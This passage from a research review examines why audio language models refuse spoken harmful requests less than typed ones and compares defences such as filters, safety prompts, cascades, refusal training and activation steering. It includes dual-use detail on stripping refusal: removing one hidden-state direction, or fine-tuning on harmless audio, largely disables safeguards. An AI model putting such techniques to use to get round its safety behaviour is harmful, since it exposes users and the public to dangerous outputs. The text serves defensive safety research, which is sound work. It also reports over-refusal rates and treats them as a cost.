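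In Qwen2.5-Omni, by contrast, compliance with spoken harmful requests rose to 9.4% after fine-tuning on recordings and 16.4% after fine-tuning on text. Roh and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' front ends. They say Audio Flamingo 3 compresses speech into representations far from those of text, while Qwen2.5-Omni passes Whisper's output straight to the backbone. That explanation looks doubtful, because *ALAS* describes a learned projection adapter in Qwen2.5-Omni as well. The fine-tuned models were also tested only on spoken harmful requests, so it is unclear whether they would still refuse typed ones, as LLaMA-Omni did.

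In Audio Flamingo 3, fine-tuning on recordings weakened a refusal signal in the last layers. The researchers averaged the hidden states of requests that the original model had refused, subtracted the average for those it had answered, and measured how far other hidden states extended in the resulting direction. At layer 26, the signal fell from about 186 to 34 after training on a quarter of the recordings and to 8 after three quarters. It stayed close to its original strength after training on a quarter of the transcripts.

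They conclude that the models still recognise harm but have stopped refusing. The frozen encoder preserves the information in the sound, but that doesn't prove the altered backbone still recognises the harm in it. The evidence from Qwen2.5-Omni is weaker still because the original model had answered only one harmful request, so one side of the subtraction comes from a single recording. The paper also says that text suppresses the signal more than recordings do, but with a quarter of the data the values are about 42 for text and 37 for recordings.

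### Removing one direction at a time

Foo and Lee altered a model's hidden states while it processed a spoken request. If removing something from a layer makes the model less likely to refuse, the refusal must depend on what was removed.

The dataset paired each of 588 harmful requests, mostly from AdvBench and covering 14 categories, with a harmless request on the same subject. For instance, a request to write malware was matched with a question about how security teams contain it. A speech synthesiser read all 1,176 requests aloud in one voice.

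Their measure is the refusal margin described earlier, $G = \log(P_{\text{refuse}} / P_{\text{comply}})$, which compares how likely an answer is to start with a refusal opener and with a compliant one. Qwen2.5-Omni's mean margin on harmful recordings was 6.85, at which a refusal opener is about 940 times as likely as a compliant one.

Next, the researchers looked for the direction in which harmful and harmless requests differ. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states at the last position before the answer, separately for harmful requests ($\mu_H$) and harmless ones ($\mu_B$). The direction is the difference between these means, scaled to length 1:

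$$r = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_B}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_B \rVert}$$

To remove it from a hidden state $x$, they subtracted the part of $x$ that points along $r$:

$$x' = \rho\,\bigl(x - (x \cdot r)\,r\bigr)$$

The factor $\rho$ restores the vector's original length, so that any effect comes from removing the direction and not from shortening the vector. They did this at every position of one layer, left the other layers unchanged and measured the margin again. To make sure the direction was not tailored to the test requests, they computed it from ten categories and tested it on the remaining four, which contain 238 pairs.

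The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Omni, which has 28 layers in its backbone. The projector is its adapter.

| Place of removal | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| Projector, one direction | −0.013 |
| Projector, 16 directions together | −0.14 |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |

A change of −7.10 in the margin cuts the odds of a refusal opener by a factor of about 1,200, while a change of −0.013 cuts them by about 1%. Removing random directions never changed the margin by more than 0.02. Putting the removed component back at layer 16 restored 95% of the lost margin. Adding the direction to harmless requests raised their margin by 7.24, making the model more likely to refuse them.

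Maps of hidden states can mislead because a layer can contain information that refusal hardly depends on. At layer 8, the direction separates harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, with a score of at least 0.997, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Yet removing it barely affects refusal. Later layers may make up for the loss, since removing the directions from layers 8 to 15 together changed the margin by −6.01. However, that range includes layer 15, which has a large effect on its own.

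The audio front end may still matter even though the effect at the projector is small. When Foo and Lee replaced the encoder's output with zeros in a test on 16 clips, the margin fell by 4.7. The difference between harmful and harmless speech may be spread over many moments of a recording, in which case no single direction averaged over the clip would capture it.

Foo and Lee's key result for the spoken-typed gap is that a direction computed from typed requests transfers to speech. They fed the same requests to the backbone as text, found the direction at layer 16, and removed it while the model processed speech. This had 0.99 times the effect of removing the direction computed from speech. In reverse, removing the speech direction while the model processed text had 0.73 times the effect of removing the text direction. Shared wording doesn't fully explain this transfer, because the effect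 on 47 paraphrased recordings was still 0.75 times the effect on the originals.

Qwen2.5-Omni therefore seems to refuse spoken and typed requests through much the same internal direction. This doesn't show that the direction came unchanged from the original text model, because the developers had tuned the backbone on audio and the typed requests apparently went through the tuned version.

### Limits of the removal experiment

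The figure of −7.10 depends heavily on the choice of harmless requests. Foo and Lee generated the harmless requests from templates, while the harmful ones are natural commands, so the direction partly captures a difference in phrasing. When they recomputed it with natural harmless prompts from XSTest, a set for detecting excessive refusal, the effect at layer 16 fell to −1.79. That makes a refusal opener about six times less likely relative to a compliant one, compared with 1,200 times for the original figure. XSTest prompts often resemble harmful ones, so subtracting their average may also have removed some of the refusal signal.

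Foo and Lee also checked directions computed between pairs of harmless groups, where there is no harm to detect. These directions changed the margin by 0.47 on average and by 1.89 at most, slightly more than the effect with natural prompts. They call this check ambiguous and describe the direction as linked to refusal, not as a pure measure of harm. The difference between layers is better supported, since the effect at layer 8 with natural prompts was only −0.03.

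A lower margin also doesn't always lead to a harmful answer. The table compares the four tested models on categories left out of the fitting.

| Model | Margin before removal | Change at the backbone layer | Change at the audio interface | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | −0.013 | 75% |
| Voxtral-Mini | 4.08 | −5.56 | −0.004 | 49% |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | +0.40 | 10% |
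| DeSTA2.5 | 8.18 | −6.03 | −0.07 | 0% |

The starting margins account for much of this. Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 started with margins so high that they would still lean towards refusal after the removal, at about 5.4 and 2.2, while Voxtral-Mini and Qwen2.5-Omni would fall below zero. These estimates are rough because they combine figures from separate runs, and they don't explain why Voxtral-Mini gave fewer harmful answers than Qwen2.5-Omni despite a lower expected margin. All the recordings were synthetic, although the contrast between layer 16 and the projector also appeared with three other voices.

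The biggest limitation is the choice of models. The method needs refusals to remove, so Foo and Lee excluded LLaMA-Omni, the model where refusal dropped most in speech. Their experiment therefore shows how refusal works in models where it mostly carries over to speech, but not why it didn't carry over in LLaMA-Omni.

### Matching explanations to models

No single cause covers all the models, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

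| Model | Most likely explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | refuses speech and text through a shared direction in the backbone | direct test on hidden states |
| Ultravox, DeSTA2.5, Voxtral-Mini | refusal of speech depends on middle to late backbone layers | direct test, but not of transfer from text |
| LLaMA-Omni | learned to answer spoken instructions without learning to refuse them | training method, and a similar effect in Audio Flamingo 3 |
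| Qwen-Audio | few or no spoken refusals in its training data | training method only |
| Qwen2-Audio | joint training and preference training on audio | training method only |
| Freeze-Omni, DiVA | the joining stage preserved or copied the backbone's refusals | training method only |
| SALMONN, Spirit LM | backbone without safety training, so few refusals to lose | high compliance with typed requests |
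| VITA-1.0 | unclear, with poor speech understanding as a complication | compliance rates only |

Foo and Lee's method could still help with LLaMA-Omni, because the model refuses typed requests and so has a refusal direction. Researchers could compute that direction from text and measure how far the model's activations for harmful and harmless speech point along it at each layer. If the two looked the same at every layer, the adapter would probably be failing to pass on the information that triggers refusal. If a difference appeared in the middle layers and then faded, the backbone would be detecting the harmful request but still answering it.

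## What restores refusal of spoken requests, and at what cost?

Developers can filter a model's inputs or outputs, add safety instructions, transcribe the speech first, or change the model itself. Luo and colleagues consider such defences underdeveloped compared with attacks, and most tests of the defences focus on attacks rather than plain spoken requests. The few tests that include plain spoken requests show large drops in compliance with harmful ones, but often more refusals of harmless ones. The effect on the gap between spoken and typed requests is less clear, because only Yang's group gives rates for both in the same audio models before and after a defence is applied.

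### Filtering answers and requests

An output filter checks a model's answers and blocks those that break a content policy. Peng and colleagues tested two filters on the twelve JALMBench models. Without a filter, the models complied with 21.5% of plain spoken requests on average. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety cut this to 12.6%, and Llama Guard 3 cut it to 0.4%, letting through about 12 of some 635 harmful answers.

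The filter sees only the answer, so it should work equally well for spoken and typed requests. If it catches a share $r$ of harmful answers in both forms, it shrinks the gap to

$$(1-r)(S-T)$$

Peng's group did not report typed rates with the filters, but the spoken average limits how large any remaining gap could be. Even if LLaMA-Omni gave every harmful answer that got past Llama Guard, it would have complied with about 5% of spoken requests, so its gap fell from 49 points to at most about 5.

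LLaMA-Omni still writes the harmful answer, so filtering it isn't refusal in the strict sense, and anyone who runs the open weights without the filter will see the answer. The filters seem to block few harmless answers. They barely changed accuracy on the spoken multiple-choice quiz, though quiz questions would rarely trigger them. In Wan and colleagues' check on text models, Llama Guard wrongly flagged only 2% of harmless answers.

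An input guard judges the request before the model answers. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) describes one that adds a small classifier to Whisper's encoder so that it can transcribe speech and judge its safety at the same time. When Feng and colleagues put a VoiceShield guard in front of their ten open models, compliance with spoken harmful requests fell only from 7.1% to 4.4%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 17.1% to 30.7%. The guard took 0.14 seconds per request.

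### Safety instructions

Peng's group also tried three typed safety instructions, all adapted from work on other kinds of model. One, AdaShield, tells the model to check the audio for harmful content, refuse if it finds any, and otherwise carry out the request. Mean compliance fell to 9.4% with AdaShield, 9.2% with FigStep's instruction and 11.9% with JailbreakBench's. AdaShield also lowered quiz accuracy by up to 6.3 points.

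The quiz understates the side effects, because its questions sound nothing like harmful requests. In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used a harder test, in which a language model turned each harmful FigStep question into a harmless one with similar wording. For example, a question about faking a bank statement became one about obtaining an official statement. The researchers read both versions aloud and added a typed request for detailed steps. The table gives the percentage of harmful questions that got a harmful answer, then the percentage of harmless questions that were refused.

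| Model | No instruction | AdaShield | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6 / 21.6 | 30.0 / 36.0 | 12.0 / 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 42.0 / 0.0 | 25.2 / 54.4 | 28.2 / 10.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 7.2 / 1.0 | 3.6 / 55.2 | 6.4 / 12.4 |
| Voxtral-Mini | 34.0 / 0.4 | 2.4 / 54.0 | 35.2 / 12.0 |

The AdaShield instruction made three of the four models refuse more than half of the harmless questions, but on a general audio benchmark it raised Qwen2-Audio's refusal rate only from 1.2% to 2.8%. It would rarely affect everyday questions, but it would often make models refuse legitimate questions about fraud or drugs.

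The refusal counts are crude because Lin's group counted as a refusal any answer containing a phrase from a list that included "avoid" and "It's important to note". That may be why Qwen2-Audio appears to refuse 21.6% of harmless questions with no instruction, while Yang's group found 1.3% on a similar set. The harmful rates are probably too high as well, because people who checked 500 of the judge model's verdicts found 43 harmless answers marked unsafe but only 3 unsafe answers marked safe.

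Feng and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they used a defensive instruction. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 7.1% to 0.3%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 17.1% to 46.1%. The number of requests that all ten models answered fell from 23 to 2, out of 200 harmful and harmless requests combined.

Typed instructions can also restore refusals lost in later training. Roh and colleagues report that a typed safety prompt cut compliance to near zero in models that fine-tuning on harmless data had made less safe. This supports their view that the models could still recognise harmful spoken requests, unless the prompt made them refuse almost everything.

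None of these groups reports how often models comply with typed requests when the instructions are in place. Their results therefore don't show whether an instruction narrows the gap between spoken and typed requests or makes the model more cautious about everything.

### Transcribing the speech first

A cascade should refuse spoken requests as often as typed ones, because its text model reads a transcript. In VoiceBench, the cascade that uses LLaMA-Omni's backbone refused nearly all spoken requests, while LLaMA-Omni itself refused few.

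A system that transcribes speech and passes the text to a language model can only be as safe as that model. Based on the rates in the first study by Yang's group, replacing Qwen-Audio with perfect transcription and Qwen-7B-Chat would cut harmful answers from 56.7% of attempts to 7.1%. Replacing SALMONN-7B with perfect transcription and its Vicuna backbone would raise them from 52.1% to 61.7%.

Transcription errors are a bigger problem with real speakers than most of these tests suggest. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) used paired recordings to compare a cascade with a model that takes audio directly as input. Switching from synthetic to human speech lowered the cascade's accuracy by 22.7 points and the other model's by 9.1. VoiceBench used synthetic speech, so its scores for cascades are probably higher than they would be with human speech.

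Transcription errors can also make a text model misread a request. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) gives examples from noisy speech in which this happened after Whisper garbled a key word. A speech model could often recover the general meaning, though in one case it replaced "rap" with "rock". For safety, the worrying errors are those that remove the sign of harm. *AudioGuard* (2026) found that training a text filter on imperfect transcripts helped with this. If the error also changes what the user seems to want, the answer will usually be harmless, so explicit refusals may fall without any rise in compliance with harmful requests.

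Transcription also removes tone, background sound and most clues about the speaker, such as whether they sound like a child or are crying. The very angry tone that made MiniCPM-o-2.6 comply more often is lost as well. Current audio models may make little use of such clues anyway. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) found that the models keep this information in their internal states but fail to use it. Ultravox behaved almost exactly like a cascade with the same backbone, though Qwen2-Audio did not.

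### Training the model to refuse speech

Yang and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of training, using questions from the text safety dataset BeaverTails, read aloud by Google's synthesiser. They froze the encoders of three Qwen models and trained LoRA weights in the backbones. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the models to reproduce 1,400 safe answers, including refusals of harmful questions. First-word training taught them only how to begin an answer, with "I" (as in "I'm sorry") for harmful questions and with their usual first word for harmless ones.

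Their main method, Reshaping Representation Space (RRS), works on hidden states and needs no written answers. GPT-4 Turbo first turned each of 700 harmful questions into a similar harmless one. The researchers then played each harmful question $d_n^h$ with a typed note asking the model to refuse, and compared its last hidden state $\tilde V$ with the state $V$ for the harmless version $d_n^b$. The average difference is

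$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\tilde V(d_n^h) - V(d_n^b)\right)$$

Some entries of $\Delta$ make "I" more likely as the first word. The researchers kept the strongest of these and set the rest to zero, which gives $\Delta^s$. Training then moved the states for harmful questions towards $V+\Delta^s$ and those for harmless questions towards $V-\Delta^s$. A penalty on large weight changes helped preserve the model's other abilities.

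The table gives harmful answers as a percentage of attempts. Results in the spoken and typed columns are with the typed instruction, and the gap is the difference between them in percentage points. The last column is the percentage of harmless spoken questions refused.

| Model and training | Spoken | Typed | Gap | Speech alone | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio, before | 56.7 | 19.5 | +37.2 | not supported | 1.1 |
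| ordinary | 24.9 | 36.3 | −11.4 | not supported | 0.4 |
| first word | 7.6 | 3.8 | +3.8 | not supported | 7.8 |
| RRS | 7.5 | 0.5 | +7.1 | not supported | 2.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio, before | 28.1 | 10.9 | +17.2 | 6.2 | 1.3 |
| ordinary | 19.7 | 36.1 | −16.5 | 19.8 | 0.7 |
| first word | 2.6 | 1.4 | +1.2 | 1.3 | 10.1 |
| RRS | 5.9 | 2.8 | +3.1 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, before | 10.0 | 13.1 | −3.1 | 8.6 | 1.7 |
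| ordinary | 34.0 | 24.0 | +10.0 | 12.7 | 0.3 |
| first word | 2.2 | 2.6 | −0.3 | 1.5 | 6.2 |
| RRS | 2.1 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

RRS made all three models safer on both spoken and typed requests, and added only 0.9 percentage points of wrong refusals on average. It narrowed the percentage-point gap between speech and text mainly because both rates of harmful answers fell towards zero. Qwen2-Audio was 2.6 times as likely to give a harmful answer to speech as to text before training, and still 2.1 times as likely afterwards. For Qwen-Audio, the ratio grew from 2.9 to 16 because it almost stopped complying with typed harmful requests, but the trained model was still far safer to use.

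A smaller gap is a poor goal by itself. Ordinary fine-tuning turned the gap negative in Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio, but partly because the models became much less safe on typed requests. Yang's group blames this on a lack of safety data suited to audio models. The training set also contained ordinary answers to harmless questions, and Roh's group found that training on such answers can make models refuse less often.

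The choice of harmless examples also matters. When the group replaced the similar harmless questions with unrelated ones, first-word training made Qwen-Audio refuse 18.1% of harmless questions instead of 7.8%. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), a study of text models, offers the explanation that refusal training also teaches a model to react to harmless words that happen to appear in harmful requests. Paired harmful and harmless questions share many of those words, so the model has to learn how the questions differ.

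RRS needs a fair amount of data. When Lin's group retrained Qwen2-Audio with RRS on only 100 question pairs, compliance stayed at about 52%. RRS also reduced Qwen-Audio's score for spoken conversation from 6.0 to 5.4 out of 10, though the two newer models lost less than 0.1.

Lu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SEA*, use artificial encodings instead of recordings. They start from the encoding of a silent clip and adjust its numbers until the model describes it as containing a chosen harmful activity or product, then pair the result with existing text safety data. Each encoding takes up to 24 seconds to make on a single graphics card. They report better safety for Qwen2-Audio, but that model is a poor test of whether the method closes a gap in refusing spoken requests, because before training it already complied with fewer plain requests given as speech alone (7.7%) than typed ones (14.7%).

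Their untrained results for Qwen-Audio are more surprising. They report 47.2% compliance with speech alone and 12.2% with text, but Yang's group says the model does not support speech-only input. If the test was sound, Qwen-Audio's large gap between speech and text doesn't depend on a typed instruction.

### Steering hidden states without training

SARSteer changes the hidden states while the model is running. Lin's group played 100 harmful questions with and without the typed sentence "I cannot assist with that." At each layer, the average change in the hidden state gives a refusal vector $\hat v$. To protect harmless requests, the group also found the ten main directions in which hidden states for harmless questions vary. With these directions as the columns of $U$, the final vector and the steered state are

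$$v = (I-UU^\top)\hat v, \qquad h' = h + 0.1\,v$$

The subtraction removes the part of the refusal vector that overlaps with ordinary harmless speech. The table gives the percentage of spoken harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6 | 10.8 |
| Kimi-Audio | 15.6 | 10.0 |
| MiDashengLM | 12.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 42.0 | 31.2 |
| Voxtral-Mini | 34.0 | 30.0 |
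| Qwen3-Omni | 7.2 | 5.2 |

Only Qwen2-Audio and MiDashengLM improved by more than 11 points. MiDashengLM's perfect score is also less impressive than it looks. Lin's group combines refusals of harmful and harmless questions in a balanced score:

$$\text{BRR} = \frac{1 + R_{\text{harmful}} - R_{\text{harmless}}}{2}$$

After steering, MiDashengLM's score fell from 57.2% to 53.2%, so its refusal rates for harmful and harmless questions differed by only 6.4 points. Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral-Mini rarely refused harmless questions after steering, at most 1.6% of the time.

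These results don't show whether steering closes the gap, because the group didn't test the steered audio models on typed questions. The group also steered Qwen2, a text-only model, and its compliance on typed questions went from 10.0% to 10.4%. With steering, Qwen2-Audio's compliance on spoken questions was 10.8%, which is close to Qwen2's typed rate, but Qwen2 may not be Qwen2-Audio's backbone.

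Two simpler steering methods raised compliance instead of lowering it. The first pushed Qwen2-Audio's hidden states from harmful speech towards harmless speech, and compliance rose to 84.0%. Given the refusal direction that Foo and Lee found, one would expect this to weaken refusal, because it makes a harmful request look harmless to the model. The second pushed from answered towards refused harmful questions, which should have helped, yet compliance rose to 90.8%. Lin's group takes the first result as a sign that safety steering can't rely on speech activations, but the second is better evidence for that view.

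### Harmful words in a harmless setting

*AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) tests requests that are harmless because of their background sound, rather than their wording as in the questions so far. The speech sounds harmful until the listener takes into account the background, such as an emergency scene. The benchmark takes background sound from 50 generated videos of farming, cooking, emergencies, games, shows and sports, and matches each with ten spoken requests. Varying the voice, emotion and speed expands these 500 clips to 3,000. Human annotators who checked 50 clips judged 92.0% harmful without the background and 95.3% harmless with it.

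The paper gives the share of harmless clips refused, $W$, and a balance score, $M$, which also depends on the share of harmful speech-only clips refused, $R$. Solving for $R$ gives

$$R = \frac{M(1-W)}{2(1-W)-M}$$

The table shows both refusal rates in percent.

| Model | Speech with harmless background | Speech alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 17.8 | 83.4 |
| MiMo-Audio | 18.0 | 41.2 |
| GPT-Audio-Mini | 20.2 | 26.0 |
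| Step-Audio-2-Mini | 26.8 | 63.6 |
| Kimi-Audio | 30.0 | 90.4 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 38.2 | 48.2 |
| GPT-Audio | 42.8 | 41.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 43.8 | 55.6 |
| Step-Audio-2 | 44.2 | 56.0 |
| MiMo-V2-Omni | 45.4 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 48.8 | 68.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 66.2 | 82.6 |

Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio refuse far less often when the background sound makes the request harmless. GPT-Audio refuses about equally often either way, so the background seems to have almost no effect on its refusals. Adding a typed description of the scene lowered wrong refusals in every model, which suggests that many of them fail to use the background sound. A cascade would do no better unless it also described the background, because its transcript would contain only the harmful-sounding words.

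Adding a safety instruction raised wrong refusals, to as much as 100% in some cases. Asking models to reason about the background and the speaker's intent before answering reduced wrong refusals from 43.0% to 18.0% in GPT-Audio and from 43.2% to 20.6% in MiMo-V2-Omni. This comparison covers only harmless clips, so the models may also have become more willing to answer harmful ones. Steering three open models away from refusal did have that effect. It reduced wrong refusals somewhat, but it also reduced correct ones, and the balance score dropped.
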